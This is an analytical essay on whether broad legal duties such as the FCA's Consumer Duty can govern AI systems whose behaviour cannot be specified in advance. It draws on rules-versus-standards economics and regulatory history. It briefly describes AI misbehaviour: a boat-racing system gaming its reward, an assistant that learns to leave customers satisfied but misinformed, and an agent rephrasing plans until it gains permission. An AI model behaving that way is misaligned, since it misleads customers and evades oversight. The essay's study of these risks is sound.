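# Can Broad Duties of Care Govern AI Systems Whose Behaviour Cannot Be Specified in Advance?

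## What these duties require, and why AI behaviour cannot be listed in advance

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm to other people. It is one of several broad duties that set a standard of conduct, such as care, loyalty or fair treatment, and leave the person under the duty to work out what that standard requires in each case. Drivers, doctors, trustees and banks all have such duties. Many businesses with these duties now use generative AI, which composes a new answer to each message. Some have begun to use agentic AI, which takes actions towards a goal, such as moving money or switching a contract, with little or no approval of each step. Nobody can list in advance everything these systems will do, so detailed instructions are hard to draft. Broad duties look like the natural substitute because they need no such list, but that does not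 show they would work.

### Rules, standards, outcomes and processes

A rule is a legal command whose content the lawmaker fixes before anyone acts. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a rule, and drivers can check the speedometer to see whether they are complying. A standard is a command whose content somebody works out afterwards for each case. "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard, because a court decides later whether 28 miles an hour was too fast on ice outside a school. Scholars of law and economics have long studied which of the two costs society less, and much of the answer depends on how often the same situation recurs.

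An outcome-based duty sets the result or quality of treatment to aim for and leaves the means open. A head teacher imposes one by telling the school cook to send every child back to class well fed, without specifying the menu. A process duty requires particular steps whatever the result. If the head also requires the cook to record the fridge temperature every morning, the cook can keep a perfect log and still serve bad lunches. Real legal regimes mix these types, so a regime's label is a poor guide to the duties it contains.

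### Negligence, loyalty and the Consumer Duty

Negligence is the part of civil law under which people who carelessly harm others must compensate them. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by failing to take reasonable care, and that the breach caused the harm. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, divides causation into two parts in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025). The harm must be one that would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and it must have been a reasonably foreseeable consequence of that conduct.

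Harm caused by an AI system can be "foreseeable" in negligence law even if its makers could not have foreseen how it would happen. The Law Commission gives the example of a domestic robot that injures an infant while cleaning. Its makers designed it to recognise people, put it through an enormous number of tests and never saw it hurt anyone, and no one can discover why it did so this time. They could argue that they had no way to foresee the harm, but the law does not require them to have foreseen the mechanism. Even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and injury to a child is plainly one of the risks of running a robot in the same room. The makers have a better defence on breach, because the claim fails if they took all reasonable precautions. The AI's unpredictability thus shifts the argument from whether they could foresee the harm to whether they took enough precautions. The Law Commission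 also notes that if everyone expects AI to do unexpected things, perhaps every harm it causes is foreseeable, in which case the test no longer separates one claim from another.

A fiduciary duty binds someone entrusted with another's affairs, such as a trustee, to act loyally and carefully in that person's interest. The duty of loyalty goes further than negligence law, because a careful adviser who takes a secret commission breaches it even if the client's investments do well. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) approaches AI through agency, the relationship in which one person (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal) and under the principal's control. The leading American restatement of agency law defines this relationship as fiduciary. Kolt argues that AI agents raise the familiar problems of agency: the agent may hold information that the principal lacks, it has discretion,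 and its loyalty is uncertain.

The Consumer Duty is the newest of the three. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, brought it into force in July 2023, after Parliament had required the regulator to consult on a duty of care. It has three layers:

- The Consumer Principle: a firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, who are mostly individuals and small businesses.
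- Three cross-cutting rules: a firm must act in good faith towards those customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm, and enable and support them to pursue their financial objectives.
- Four outcomes, each with more detailed rules: products and services, price and value, consumer understanding, and consumer support.

The cross-cutting rules exhaust the principle, so a firm that satisfies all three has satisfied it. The four outcomes add detail without exhausting anything.

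The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to "deliver good outcomes" but not to guarantee them. The FCA's *PRIN 2A The Consumer Duty*, the rulebook chapter that contains the Duty, holds firms to the standard reasonably expected of a prudent firm that does the same kind of business, offers the same product and takes proper account of its customers' needs. The FCA's *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* (2022) adds that individual customers will not always get good outcomes or avoid poor ones. A firm is responsible only for harm that was reasonably foreseeable at the time, given what it knew or should have known. The FCA's *PRIN 2A.2 Cross-cutting obligations*, last updated in June 2026, still states that firms are not responsible for preventing all harm. For instance, a mortgage carries a risk of repossession, and a lender that reasonably believes the borrower understood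 and accepted that risk does not breach the rule by failing to prevent it. The Duty also does not create a fiduciary relationship where none existed, so the firm may still seek a profit.

So the Consumer Duty judges conduct, much as negligence does, though the FCA can act on a risk of harm without waiting for an injured claimant. The prudent-firm test is also demanding. The FCA warns that long-term products whose outcome is hard to predict may call for greater care, and a firm that finds a seemingly reasonable solution must also consider whether it works for all affected customers or only some. The same chapter also imposes process duties. Firms must run a product approval process, test communications where appropriate, monitor whether some groups of customers fare worse than others, and have the board review a report on outcomes at least once a year. The broader obligations sit above these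 duties because a firm could fulfil all of them and still treat its customers badly.

In its consultation paper *Consumer Duty* (2026), the FCA proposes to replace the 2022 guidance but says the core objective of good outcomes will stay the same. It expects to make any new rules in the first quarter of 2027.

### The duties bind people and firms

None of these duties binds software. An AI system has no legal personality in English law, as the Law Commission explains, so nobody can sue or prosecute it, and a claimant must find a person or company to hold liable. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of legal experts, started from the same premise in its legal statement of July 2026, according to the law firm Freshfields. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026) reports that the taskforce concluded from this that a business cannot escape responsibility for false information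 because a chatbot produced it, and that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the chain. In the American definition of agency that Kolt quotes, both parties are also persons, so an AI agent is not an agent in that sense, however much it does unaided.

The law therefore governs an AI system only indirectly. It applies to the deployer, the firm that offers the system to customers, or to the developer that built the model, and one of them has to act on the system. The deployer's control may be limited. In the Law Commission's example of a hospital diagnostic tool, the healthcare provider can stop using the tool at any time but may have had little control over its design. Other companies in the chain may have shaped the tool a great deal without ever meeting a patient. A duty on the deployer can work only through what the deployer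 can change.

### Why nobody can list what the system will do

An imaginary British bank offers its customers a pension assistant that runs on a general-purpose language model licensed from a developer. Customers ask it whether to combine old pensions, how much to pay in, or what happens if they take cash early. With their permission, it can also fill in forms and start transfers. It holds one million conversations a month, no two alike. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance commissioned by the FCA's board, found that one in five UK adults are already open to letting AI make decisions for them, with pensions among the areas of strongest demand.

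Suppose the assistant replaced an older tool that asked ten yes-or-no questions and then displayed a stored reply. There are 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and each always produces the same reply. A compliance team could read every reply in a week or two, and a lawmaker could, in principle, write rules for the tool line by line.

The new assistant accepts whatever the customer types. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10^94 possible messages that are 20 items long. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones for anyone to read. A real conversation also contains many messages, and each one changes the meaning of the next.

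Then there is chance. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every candidate a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one candidate at random, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the front-runner. If candidate *i* has score *z* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

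$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two candidate words score 2 and 1, the higher-scoring word has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen at a temperature of 1 and an 88 per cent chance at 0.5. Its chance approaches certainty as the temperature approaches zero. If an answer contains 20 such choices at a temperature of 1, only about one run in 500 will take the likelier word every time.

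Setting the temperature to zero would make the bank's system much more consistent, but its answers could still vary. *M-GATE* (2026) describes how small numerical differences in the way the provider's computers process requests can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and how one such change can alter the rest of the answer. *GYROval* (2026) recounts a test in which the company Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. With software written to remove the effect of these numerical differences, all 1,000 were identical. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated model, gave distinct outputs in roughly 24 per cent of runs when researchers repeated a prompt exactly at temperature zero. Altering the prompts raised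 that to 57 per cent. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer.

These figures count differences in wording, and two differently worded answers may contain the same advice. They also measure how much answers to the same conversation vary, which engineers know how to fix. Even if the assistant always answered the same conversation in the same way, the bank would still have no list of its answers in advance, because customers never have identical conversations.

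Tailoring answers to each customer further widens the range of what an assistant might say, and the law encourages it. The FCA expects a firm dealing with a particular customer to pay appropriate regard to that customer's needs and characteristics. If a bank made its assistant give everyone the same approved paragraph, the answers would be predictable but much less useful to, for example, a recently widowed customer with three small pensions. Yet Mills points out that a firm may have to show why it treated one customer differently from another, which is difficult if nobody can reconstruct the basis for an answer.

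Once the assistant acts as well as talks, the sequence of steps varies too. Mills uses "agentic" only for systems that choose for themselves how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to ask a human. A single task with ten steps and four options at each step has over a million possible routes. The tasks are also getting longer. Mills cites measurements by the research group METR of the length of software task that leading systems could finish about half the time. That length rose from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, and Mills adds that there were early signs that week-long tasks could follow. These measurements are of software tasks, so a pension transfer may be easier or harder for an agent than its length suggests.

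Finally, the bank's test results can become outdated because the assistant and the conditions it works in change. The developer may replace the underlying model; Mills counted more than 20 releases of frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026. Even an unchanged model can become less reliable as products, fraud patterns and customers change.

The bank can still foresee that some customers will get bad answers, even though it can't know which customers or what the answers will be. An error that occurs once in 10,000 conversations will occur about 100 times a month. The bank is in the same position as the robot's makers, except that it can expect the harm to recur every month, and the dispute is again about precautions.

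### Three senses of "govern"

People who say a broad duty can govern such a system may mean different things. Suppose a 58-year-old customer asks the pension assistant about cashing in a pension, its answer leaves out the income tax due on most of the money, and she goes ahead.

One meaning is guidance beforehand on what to build. The bank could have learned from its duty that it must consider her needs and test its communications where appropriate, but not how many test conversations are enough or how often a prudent bank's assistant may omit the tax. A vague duty can lead to too much caution as easily as too little. The FCA reports that some wholesale firms, which mostly deal with other institutions, applied the Consumer Duty more widely than the regulator intended, possibly because they wanted to be sure of meeting expectations set in general terms.

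Another is identifying a wrong afterwards. The lack of a list matters much less here, because a court or ombudsman with the transcript needs to judge only that conversation and the care the bank took over its system. But somebody has to notice the wrong first, and Mills warns that customers of more autonomous systems may suffer losses before they are aware of them. The transcript may also show that an answer was bad without showing that the bank was careless. Proving that outcomes are good across a million conversations is also a hard statistical problem for a bank or regulator.

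The remaining meaning is changing behaviour, so that fewer customers are misled next month. The FCA credits its use of the Duty with £4 billion a year in extra interest on easy-access savings, by its own estimate. But savings rates are unusually easy to monitor, because each is a single published number that anyone can compare across banks, and a conversation about pensions can't be checked that way.

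A duty can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. If an ombudsman finds for the customer two years later, after the bank has replaced the model, she gets her money back, but the current assistant may be no better. Or the bank's lawyers may worry enough to shut the assistant down before anyone has complained. The duty has then changed the bank's behaviour without a finding of fault, but perhaps not for the better, given that only about 9 per cent of UK consumers receive traditional regulated advice.

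## Legal and economic theory of rules and standards

Rules and standards differ in when someone works out what proper care involves. The legal economist Kaplow (1992) asked in *Rules Versus Standards* which timing costs society less, and his answer is still the usual starting point.

### When a rule is worth writing

A law costs money when lawmakers write it, when the people subject to it find out what it requires of them, and when a court or official applies it to what they did. A rule costs more to write than a standard because lawmakers must investigate the conduct and decide in advance what to allow. Before setting a speed limit for a mountain road, for example, someone has to survey the bends. Lawmakers can write a standard such as "drive with reasonable care" without a survey, but then every driver has to judge the bends, and a court has to hear evidence about them after a crash.

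The cost of writing a law comes once, while the other costs recur with every case, so rules suit conduct that is frequent and similar. If the conduct is rare, or varies so much that the answer to one case doesn't help with the next, a standard is cheaper, because lawmakers who write a rule pay to answer questions that may never come up.

Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. A rule may therefore produce more compliance than a standard, even if a court would reach the same result under both.

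Here is an illustration with invented figures. A rule costs £5 million to write and £100 per case to apply, and a standard costs £0.5 million to write and £1,000 per case to apply. If *F* is the cost of writing and *c* is the cost per case, they break even at

$$N^* = \frac{F_{rule} - F_{standard}}{c_{standard} - c_{rule}} = \frac{5{,}000{,}000 - 500{,}000}{1{,}000 - 100} = 5{,}000 \text{ cases}$$

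Below 5,000 cases the standard is cheaper, and above that the rule is.

Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. A rule can be as intricate as a tax code, so lawmakers can write rules even for varied conduct. They could write a rule with 10,000 branches, but they would have to work out every branch in advance, whereas a court applying a standard decides only the cases that reach it. They could also write a short, crude rule, which would forbid some harmless conduct and permit some harmful conduct.

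### Rules that wear out

Now suppose that lawmakers must rewrite the rule at full cost for each new generation of AI models, while the standard stays as it is. Over ten generations, the rule costs £50 million to write and needs 55,000 cases to break even. If each revision costs only £1 million, the rule breaks even at 15,000 cases.

Some rules last much longer than others. "Tell customers who ask about cashing in a pension that most of the money is taxable" makes sense whatever model a bank uses, because the rule is about pensions. "Hold 500 test conversations before launch" depends on the technology, and 500 may be far too few once the assistant can also move money. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which examines proposals to certify that AI systems obey the law before release, warns against clearing a system just once. A model can pass standard tests and still fail after a small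 change in how someone frames a task, so the paper calls for new tests whenever an agent's autonomy, tools or operating environment changes. Anyone who writes rules about testing should therefore expect to keep revising them.

### Conduct that is both frequent and varied

This theory is hard to apply to AI conduct because such conduct is extremely frequent, which favours rules, but also extremely varied, which favours standards. The imaginary bank's pension assistant holds a million conversations a month. If they were all alike, the rule in the example would recover its cost within four hours.

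Suppose the conversations fall into 10,000 situations that call for different treatment. The second most common situation comes up half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Each situation needs its own £5 million rule, but a single standard covers them all. A rule is worth writing only if its situation comes up at least 5,556 times before the rule becomes outdated. If rules last a month, 18 situations come up often enough, and they make up 36 per cent of conversations. If rules last a year, about 220 do, and they make up 61 per cent.

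The result depends heavily on the cost of each rule. At £50,000 per rule, about 1,840 situations would qualify for a rule even if rules lasted only a month, and these would cover 83 per cent of conversations. Thousands of rare situations would still have no rule. The theory therefore favours rules for what customers ask most often and a broad duty for everything else. As models make rules obsolete faster, the duty has to cover more situations.

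The cost of applying the standard is also a problem. At £1,000 a conversation, the bank would spend £1 billion a month deciding what reasonable care required. It can't afford that, so it must either check a small sample or rely on the software to apply the standard itself. Only experiments can show whether software can do that.

Standards also depend on hindsight: a court can normally examine one event that has already happened. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a study partly funded by Microsoft, argue that AI reduces this advantage. Investigators may be unable to reproduce what the system did, and its explanation of its own reasoning may be false. If each case then needs £10,000 of expert evidence instead of £1,000, the break-even point in the first example falls from 5,000 cases to about 455. So opacity favours rules, at least those that an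 official can check by reading a transcript without knowing why the model wrote what it did.

### Incomplete contracts and incomplete objectives

Fiduciary duty has its own economic theory, which starts from contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible circumstance. Nobody can write one, and the gaps in actual contracts are widest when one person gives another broad control of their affairs. A client can't tell an investment manager in advance which trade to make in every market, and probably couldn't judge afterwards whether the manager had made the right one.

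The American scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in 1993 that fiduciary duty exists to fill such gaps. The manager makes one general promise of loyalty in place of thousands of specific ones. In a dispute, the court asks what the two sides would have agreed if they could have bargained over the issue beforehand at no cost. Critics reply that loyalty is a moral obligation and that courts do not derive it from imaginary bargains. A trustee who makes a secret profit must usually hand it over even if the beneficiary lost nothing, which does not look like compensation for a broken contract. A defender of the contract theory can answer that clients would have insisted on that remedy because secret profits are hard to detect.

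Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) point out in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that AI designers face a similar problem. In reinforcement learning, designers specify a reward function, which gives a score to each action in each situation, and the system learns to score highly. When OpenAI rewarded a system with the points in a boat-racing video game, the system learned to score well by circling the targets without finishing the race.

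Such gaps have much the same causes in both fields. Nobody can anticipate every circumstance, and anticipating more of them takes time and money. Some things that matter cannot be verified or, in AI, turned into a reward that a system can learn from. Contract drafters and AI designers may also leave a gap on purpose until they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, where a complete contract would need the right score for every possible pair of input and output.

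Outside norms fill the gaps in a worker's contract, but not in a robot's reward function. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase is in her way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks round it because she knows that a court or her employer would treat care for the vase as an implied term, and she would be embarrassed to break it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suspect that any robust solution will need AI that can consult outside norms as the worker does. They think that writing in the norms one by one would be as hopeless as writing a complete contract. Even the norm of protecting the vase has exceptions, since the worker should let it break if the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need.

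In Kolt's example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any platform, when it must ask for consent and whether it may delegate work to other agents, though an employee would assume there were limits.

A broad duty on the bank therefore fills the gaps in its obligations to its customers, but not those in its instructions to its assistant, which are a second incomplete contract. Unlike the worker, the assistant has no job or reputation to lose, so the bank has to build care for the customer into it through training, instructions and checks. The 2018 robot is a harsh comparison, because language models pick up a good deal of ordinary custom from human writing, but how reliably they act on it has to be tested by experiment.

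The economics of incentives also shows a danger in combining rules with a broad duty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a 1991 paper by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that when an agent has several tasks and only some can be measured, strong rewards for those tasks draw effort away from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. If the bank trains its assistant to keep conversations short and complaints low, the assistant may learn to send customers away satisfied but misinformed. Likewise, if inspectors can check whether a bank meets one duty but not another, the bank has good reason to spend its money on the first.

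### Personalised legal instructions

Technology might also change the costs of rules and standards so much that lawmakers no longer have to choose between them. Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predict that lawmakers will state a general goal and machines will translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, called "micro-directives", for particular situations. A driver's dashboard would show a speed limit of 23, calculated for that driver on that road in that weather, instead of a fixed limit of 30 or an instruction to take reasonable care. The driver would know exactly what to do, as with a rule, and the command would fit the circumstances, as with a standard.

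In the cost model, lawmakers can write a separate rule for each situation when prediction is cheap. If software can write a rule for £900 and applying it costs £100, the rule costs the same as the £1,000 standard the first time it is used. The idea also suits AI systems better than people, since software can look up a new command at every step.

Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* makes a rival forecast from the same technology. It argues that better legal search and prediction strengthen the case for standards by reducing their main disadvantage, uncertainty. If software cuts the cost of applying the standard in the first example from £1,000 to £200, the break-even point rises from 5,000 cases to 45,000. Whether cheap computation favours rules or standards therefore depends on which costs it cuts most, and the argument alone doesn't establish that.

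The prediction has other difficulties:

- Someone still has to state the goal. A machine that turns "good outcomes for pension customers" into commands is itself an AI system with an incomplete objective, and its mistakes would now be law.
- Software predicts best where it has many similar past decisions to learn from. Ordinary rules already work well there, and the unfamiliar situations that most need a standard have the fewest precedents.
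- The catalogue could not exist as a document. There are too many possible conversations, so software would have to compose each command on demand, and nobody could read the law in advance.
- An agent that can query the system may keep rephrasing its plan until it gets permission. A broad duty is harder to get round in this way, because a court can look at the plan as a whole.

The first difficulty seems to me the most serious, because faster or cheaper computers do nothing to remove it.

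### Black's paradoxes

*Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) examines an earlier attempt to govern by broad standards. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, had begun to rely more on general principles, such as treating customers fairly, and less on detailed rules.

A case against Citigroup shows the appeal of broad standards. Five traders in its London office developed a program that sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, and they then bought €3.8 billion back at lower prices. No rule forbade the strategy because no rule-maker had imagined it. In 2005 the FSA fined Citigroup £4 million for breaching two principles, one on due care and one on proper organisation and risk management, and made it give up almost £10 million in profit. But the traders had designed the strategy themselves. If an AI agent had come up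 with it, the regulator would have had to show that the bank should have guarded against something its own staff had not thought of.

Black identifies seven paradoxes in this kind of regulation:

- Interpretation: general words can acquire very specific meanings. The rules of London's junior stock market did not say what share of a company the public must be able to buy, but the exchange's rule of thumb was at least 10 per cent.
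- Communication: principles use plain language, but regulators then explain them in so many speeches and papers that firms worry about having missed something.
- Compliance: firms may choose their own methods, but uncertainty makes them cautious, and consultants sell them all similar systems.
- Enforcement: principles lose credibility if the regulator never enforces them, but if it punishes every misjudgement, firms demand detailed rules.
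- Internal management: principles give strong compliance departments more influence and overload weak ones.
- Ethics: principles invite firms to ask what is right, but their uncertainty can lead firms to ask what they can get away with.
- Trust: principles can build trust between regulator and firm, but they work only where some trust already exists.

AI may sharpen the compliance paradox. If banks respond to an uncertain duty by buying the same assistant other banks use, one flaw can mislead customers of all of them at once. AI may also sharpen the ethical paradox, because a bank that can estimate its assistant's error rate can also estimate the resulting fines.

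Black set out to identify tensions and had little data on how often they occurred. She stressed that many of them also arise under detailed rules, since firms still calculate their chances of getting caught. After the financial crisis, Black wrote in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* (2010) that the approach's reputation had been severely damaged.

### Fair warning

The oldest objection to vague duties is that they are unfair, because people should be able to find out what the law requires before it punishes them. The pension bank, for example, could learn from a penalty notice that its 2,000 test conversations were too few, though nobody had told it how many would be enough. Bernstein (2025) makes a related complaint in *The Rule of Law's Lack of Rules*, arguing that the United States Supreme Court's broad standards often lead to inconsistent and unworkable results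 in lower courts.

Defenders of standards reply that the vagueness is temporary, because each court decision turns a small part of the standard into something like a rule. Once a court has held that 28 miles an hour was too fast on ice outside a school, later drivers know more than the first one did. Guidance can also clarify a standard before an accident happens. Black describes how the FSA promised that industry guidance it had confirmed would be a "shield" and not a "sword". A firm could rely on it as a defence, but the FSA would not punish a firm merely for departing from it. The regulator also had to show that a firm was at fault before penalising it for breaching a principle, which makes the lack of warning less harsh.

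Standards do not always harden in this way. Coenen (2014), in *Rules Against Rulification*, examines cases in which the Supreme Court stops lower courts from turning its standards into rules. He thinks the Court should do this only sparingly, partly because it then loses the lower courts' help in refining the law.

Guidance can also weaken the duty it explains. According to Reed and colleagues, regulators often state or imply that a firm which followed the guidance will only have to put things right for the future. They argue that this reduces outcome-based duties to "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but falls well short of a guarantee. The contrast with a guarantee is too strong for the Consumer Duty, which never guaranteed outcomes. But while guidance gives firms clearer warning, customers lose some protection in cases the regulator did not foresee.

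AI models can also change faster than courts decide cases. Suppose a decision takes two years to arrive and the bank changes its model every six months. The court is then judging a model that the bank has replaced four times. A ruling that a prudent bank tells customers about the tax on their pensions is as useful for the fifth model as for the first. A ruling that a particular test would have caught the omission is less useful, because the fifth model may pass that test and fail in some other way. Reed and colleagues make the same point about supervision. They argue that regulators struggle to turn breaches into guidance for the industry because an individual breach is little evidence of whether that system, or a similar one, will do the same again.

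The reply to the fair-warning objection is therefore strong when applied to what firms owe their customers, but much weaker when applied to how firms should build and test their systems. Regulators could narrow this gap by specifying a tolerable rate of serious errors instead of a testing method, since a rate means the same thing for every model. They would then need a reliable way to measure that rate.

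### Costs and detection

The break-even point between a rule and a standard for pension assistants depends on facts that the theory identifies but does not provide: what it costs to write a workable rule, how long the rule lasts and what it costs to judge a disputed answer. Firms know many of these costs better than regulators do, and they have a reason to overstate the cost of care when arguing about what is reasonable.

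Detection matters at least as much. Suppose a bank can save £2 million by testing less and would face a £10 million fine if the regulator found out. If the chance of detection is below one in five, the bank expects to gain by testing less, whether the law is a rule or a standard.

The form of the law may still affect what firms believe about that chance. Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, model a state that sometimes lacks the resources to enforce its laws. When the state leaves obvious breaches of a rule unpunished, firms learn that they can sometimes break it without being punished. When it takes no action under a standard, they can't be sure whether it lacks the resources or found their conduct acceptable, so they may go on complying. This result is theoretical, and the uncertainty also has a drawback, because a careful bank can't tell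 whether its precautions are excessive.

Detection also depends partly on the firm. Reed and colleagues point out that a firm that monitors thoroughly produces evidence against itself, while one that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance. A bank that reviews every conversation might find 100 bad answers a month that it would have missed if it had reviewed none. The Consumer Duty requires monitoring and holds firms responsible for what they should have known, but this weakens the excuse only if the FCA also investigates the banks that report no problems.

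## Regulation by results in other industries

Long before generative AI, regulators of buildings, engines, meat and nuclear plants told firms what to achieve and let them choose the method. This approach is usually called performance-based regulation, and it takes two forms that are easy to confuse. One is a rule, such as a numerical limit on exhaust fumes, which still leaves the engineering open. The other is a standard, such as a requirement that a house keep out "undue dampness". The Consumer Duty is much closer to a standard.

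### New Zealand's leaky buildings

By the 1980s, 19 New Zealand government departments administered building provisions in more than 30 Acts, and local bylaws differed around the country, according to the *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002). Parliament passed a new Building Act in 1991, and a single national code took effect in January 1993. The code described how a finished building had to perform. Its clause on rain, as set out in a later edition (building.govt.nz, *E2 External Moisture*), requires roofs and exterior walls to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage.

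A builder could show compliance in two ways. The easy way was to follow an "acceptable solution", a recipe of materials and methods approved by the new regulator, the Building Industry Authority. This was a safe harbour, because councils had to accept it. Anything else was an "alternative solution", and the council had to be "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that it would meet the code. The inquiry later urged the regulator to develop clearer criteria for that test. Developers could also go to a private certifier, whose certificate the council had to accept. The Act did not require inspections during construction, as May (2004) points out in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*.

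In the mid-1990s a Mediterranean style of house became popular in New Zealand. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* describes these houses as having no eaves, plenty of balconies, and a continuous outer skin of fibre cement, stucco or plaster-coated polystyrene over a timber frame. From 1995 the timber was often untreated, and many of the houses had no drainage cavity behind the skin. New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and wind drives much of its heavy rain into cracks and joints. Water got behind the skin, couldn't get out, and rotted the frames.

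*Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) describes how the industry drifted into this combination without anyone choosing it, adopting the style and giving up timber treatment at separate times and for separate reasons. Each change removed one of the defences that had kept older houses dry. Even the people who warned about particular changes did not foresee how whole buildings could fail.

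May reports that the councils and certifiers who checked the buildings could not judge how the new cladding would perform and had little guidance from above. Some councils were lenient with developers to attract building work. Developers could choose a lenient district, and then choose between the council and a private certifier. May calls this a race to the bottom. A large site could have more than 50 subcontractors, and Hunn and colleagues heard complaints that no one took overall responsibility any more. Volume builders who reused proven designs generally avoided the leaks.

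Symptoms appeared in the mid-1990s, but the regulator did not tell the responsible minister about them until April 2002. According to Scoop's *Government strengthens BIA, welcomes Hunn report*, the regulator's chairman apologised for the delay and said that anything he could have reported earlier would have been anecdotal. Early evidence of a new kind of failure is usually anecdotal, so a regulator that waits for firm figures will act late.

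### What the leaks cost, and who paid

PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated in 2009 that about 42,000 homes were affected, within a range of 22,000 to 89,000, and that repairs would cost NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 dollars. Easton (2010), in *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience*, treats that cost as the lowest of several estimates, which run up to NZ$33 billion.

Layton argues that the repair bill overstates the cost of the reform. Converting the bill to 1991 prices halves it. Discounting future repairs at 8 per cent a year, removing leaks that would have happened under the old rules, and making some smaller adjustments brings it down to about NZ$1.4 billion. New Zealand constructed NZ$77 billion of buildings between 1993 and 2005, so the reform would have paid for itself if freer methods had made construction about 1.8 per cent more productive. That threshold is too low, because Layton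 discounts the repairs but not the construction. Treating both the same way roughly doubles the required gain, to between 3 and 4 per cent. The estimate also leaves out illness and stress, which Layton acknowledges but could not price. The reform may still have been worth having, although Layton calls it a regulatory failure.

Councils, rather than the people who had made the mistakes, bore most of the cost. Builders, designers and councils could all be liable, but many building firms no longer existed, and some developers had liquidated their companies as soon as a project was finished. New Zealand law required the remaining parties to cover the missing shares. Central government eventually joined a scheme in which it and the local council each paid a quarter of an owner's approved repair costs if the owner agreed not to sue them.

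Duties of care had applied throughout, and Hunn and colleagues thought there would probably have been no problem if everyone had acted professionally and met them. But a duty has little effect on a developer who expects to dissolve the company before any rot appears.

May argues that New Zealand gave builders flexibility without holding anyone accountable for the results. He does not blame the performance-based code itself, because similar cladding also leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States, under more prescriptive codes. Vancouver stopped the use of that type of cladding until Canada had updated its code, while in New Zealand the problem was left to worsen for years. May calls accountability for results the "Achilles' heel" of performance-based regulation, and thinks New Zealand's old regime would very likely have caught the leaks before they became a crisis. That last judgement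 is speculative, but the Canadian experience makes it reasonable.

New Zealand's 2004 building regime was still performance-based but more conservative, according to Mumford (2010) in *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*. It did not end the leaks. In *Industry perceptions of weathertightness failure in residential construction*, Nuth (2020) asked builders why new homes still let in water.

### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

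The Volkswagen scandal happened despite a precise rule. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had set a numerical limit on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and had a laboratory test for them. Some of Volkswagen's diesel engines could not meet the limit without losing performance, so the company installed a device that got them through the test, as Resources' *Measuring Fuel Economy and Emissions* explains. The cars exceeded the limit on the road for seven years. The company's chief executive resigned, and Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, put the judgment against it at $14.7 billion.

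In the 1990s, the EPA tested diesel truck engines at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged the results. Manufacturers built engines that passed, but *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, published in The Regulatory Review, reports that after a while on the road the onboard computers allegedly changed the fuel mix to favour responsiveness. The EPA sued in 1998 and the manufacturers paid $83 million, then a record for the agency, but Volkswagen still went on to cheat on emissions tests.

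A firm can also pass a regulator's test honestly and still defeat its purpose, if the regulator measures one thing it cares about and overlooks another. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese gives two examples in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017). American regulators required medicine containers that children could not open. Many adults couldn't open them either, and some who did left the caps off, which put children at greater risk. Regulators also tested air bags on dummies the size of an average man, and the bags that passed created new dangers for children and small adults.

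### When to prescribe results, and when to require a plan

*The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) concludes that regulation by results works poorly when the regulator can't adequately define, measure or monitor performance. New Zealand had trouble with all three. The EPA had defined the performance it wanted and could measure it, but monitored it only in the laboratory, not on the road.

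In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) treat this as a choice between regulatory tools. They base the choice on whether the regulator can cheaply measure the result, or something that closely tracks it, and on whether firms are alike and their technology is stable.

| | Firms alike, technology stable | Firms varied or technology changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Result cheap to measure** | Prescribe the means or the result | Prescribe the result |
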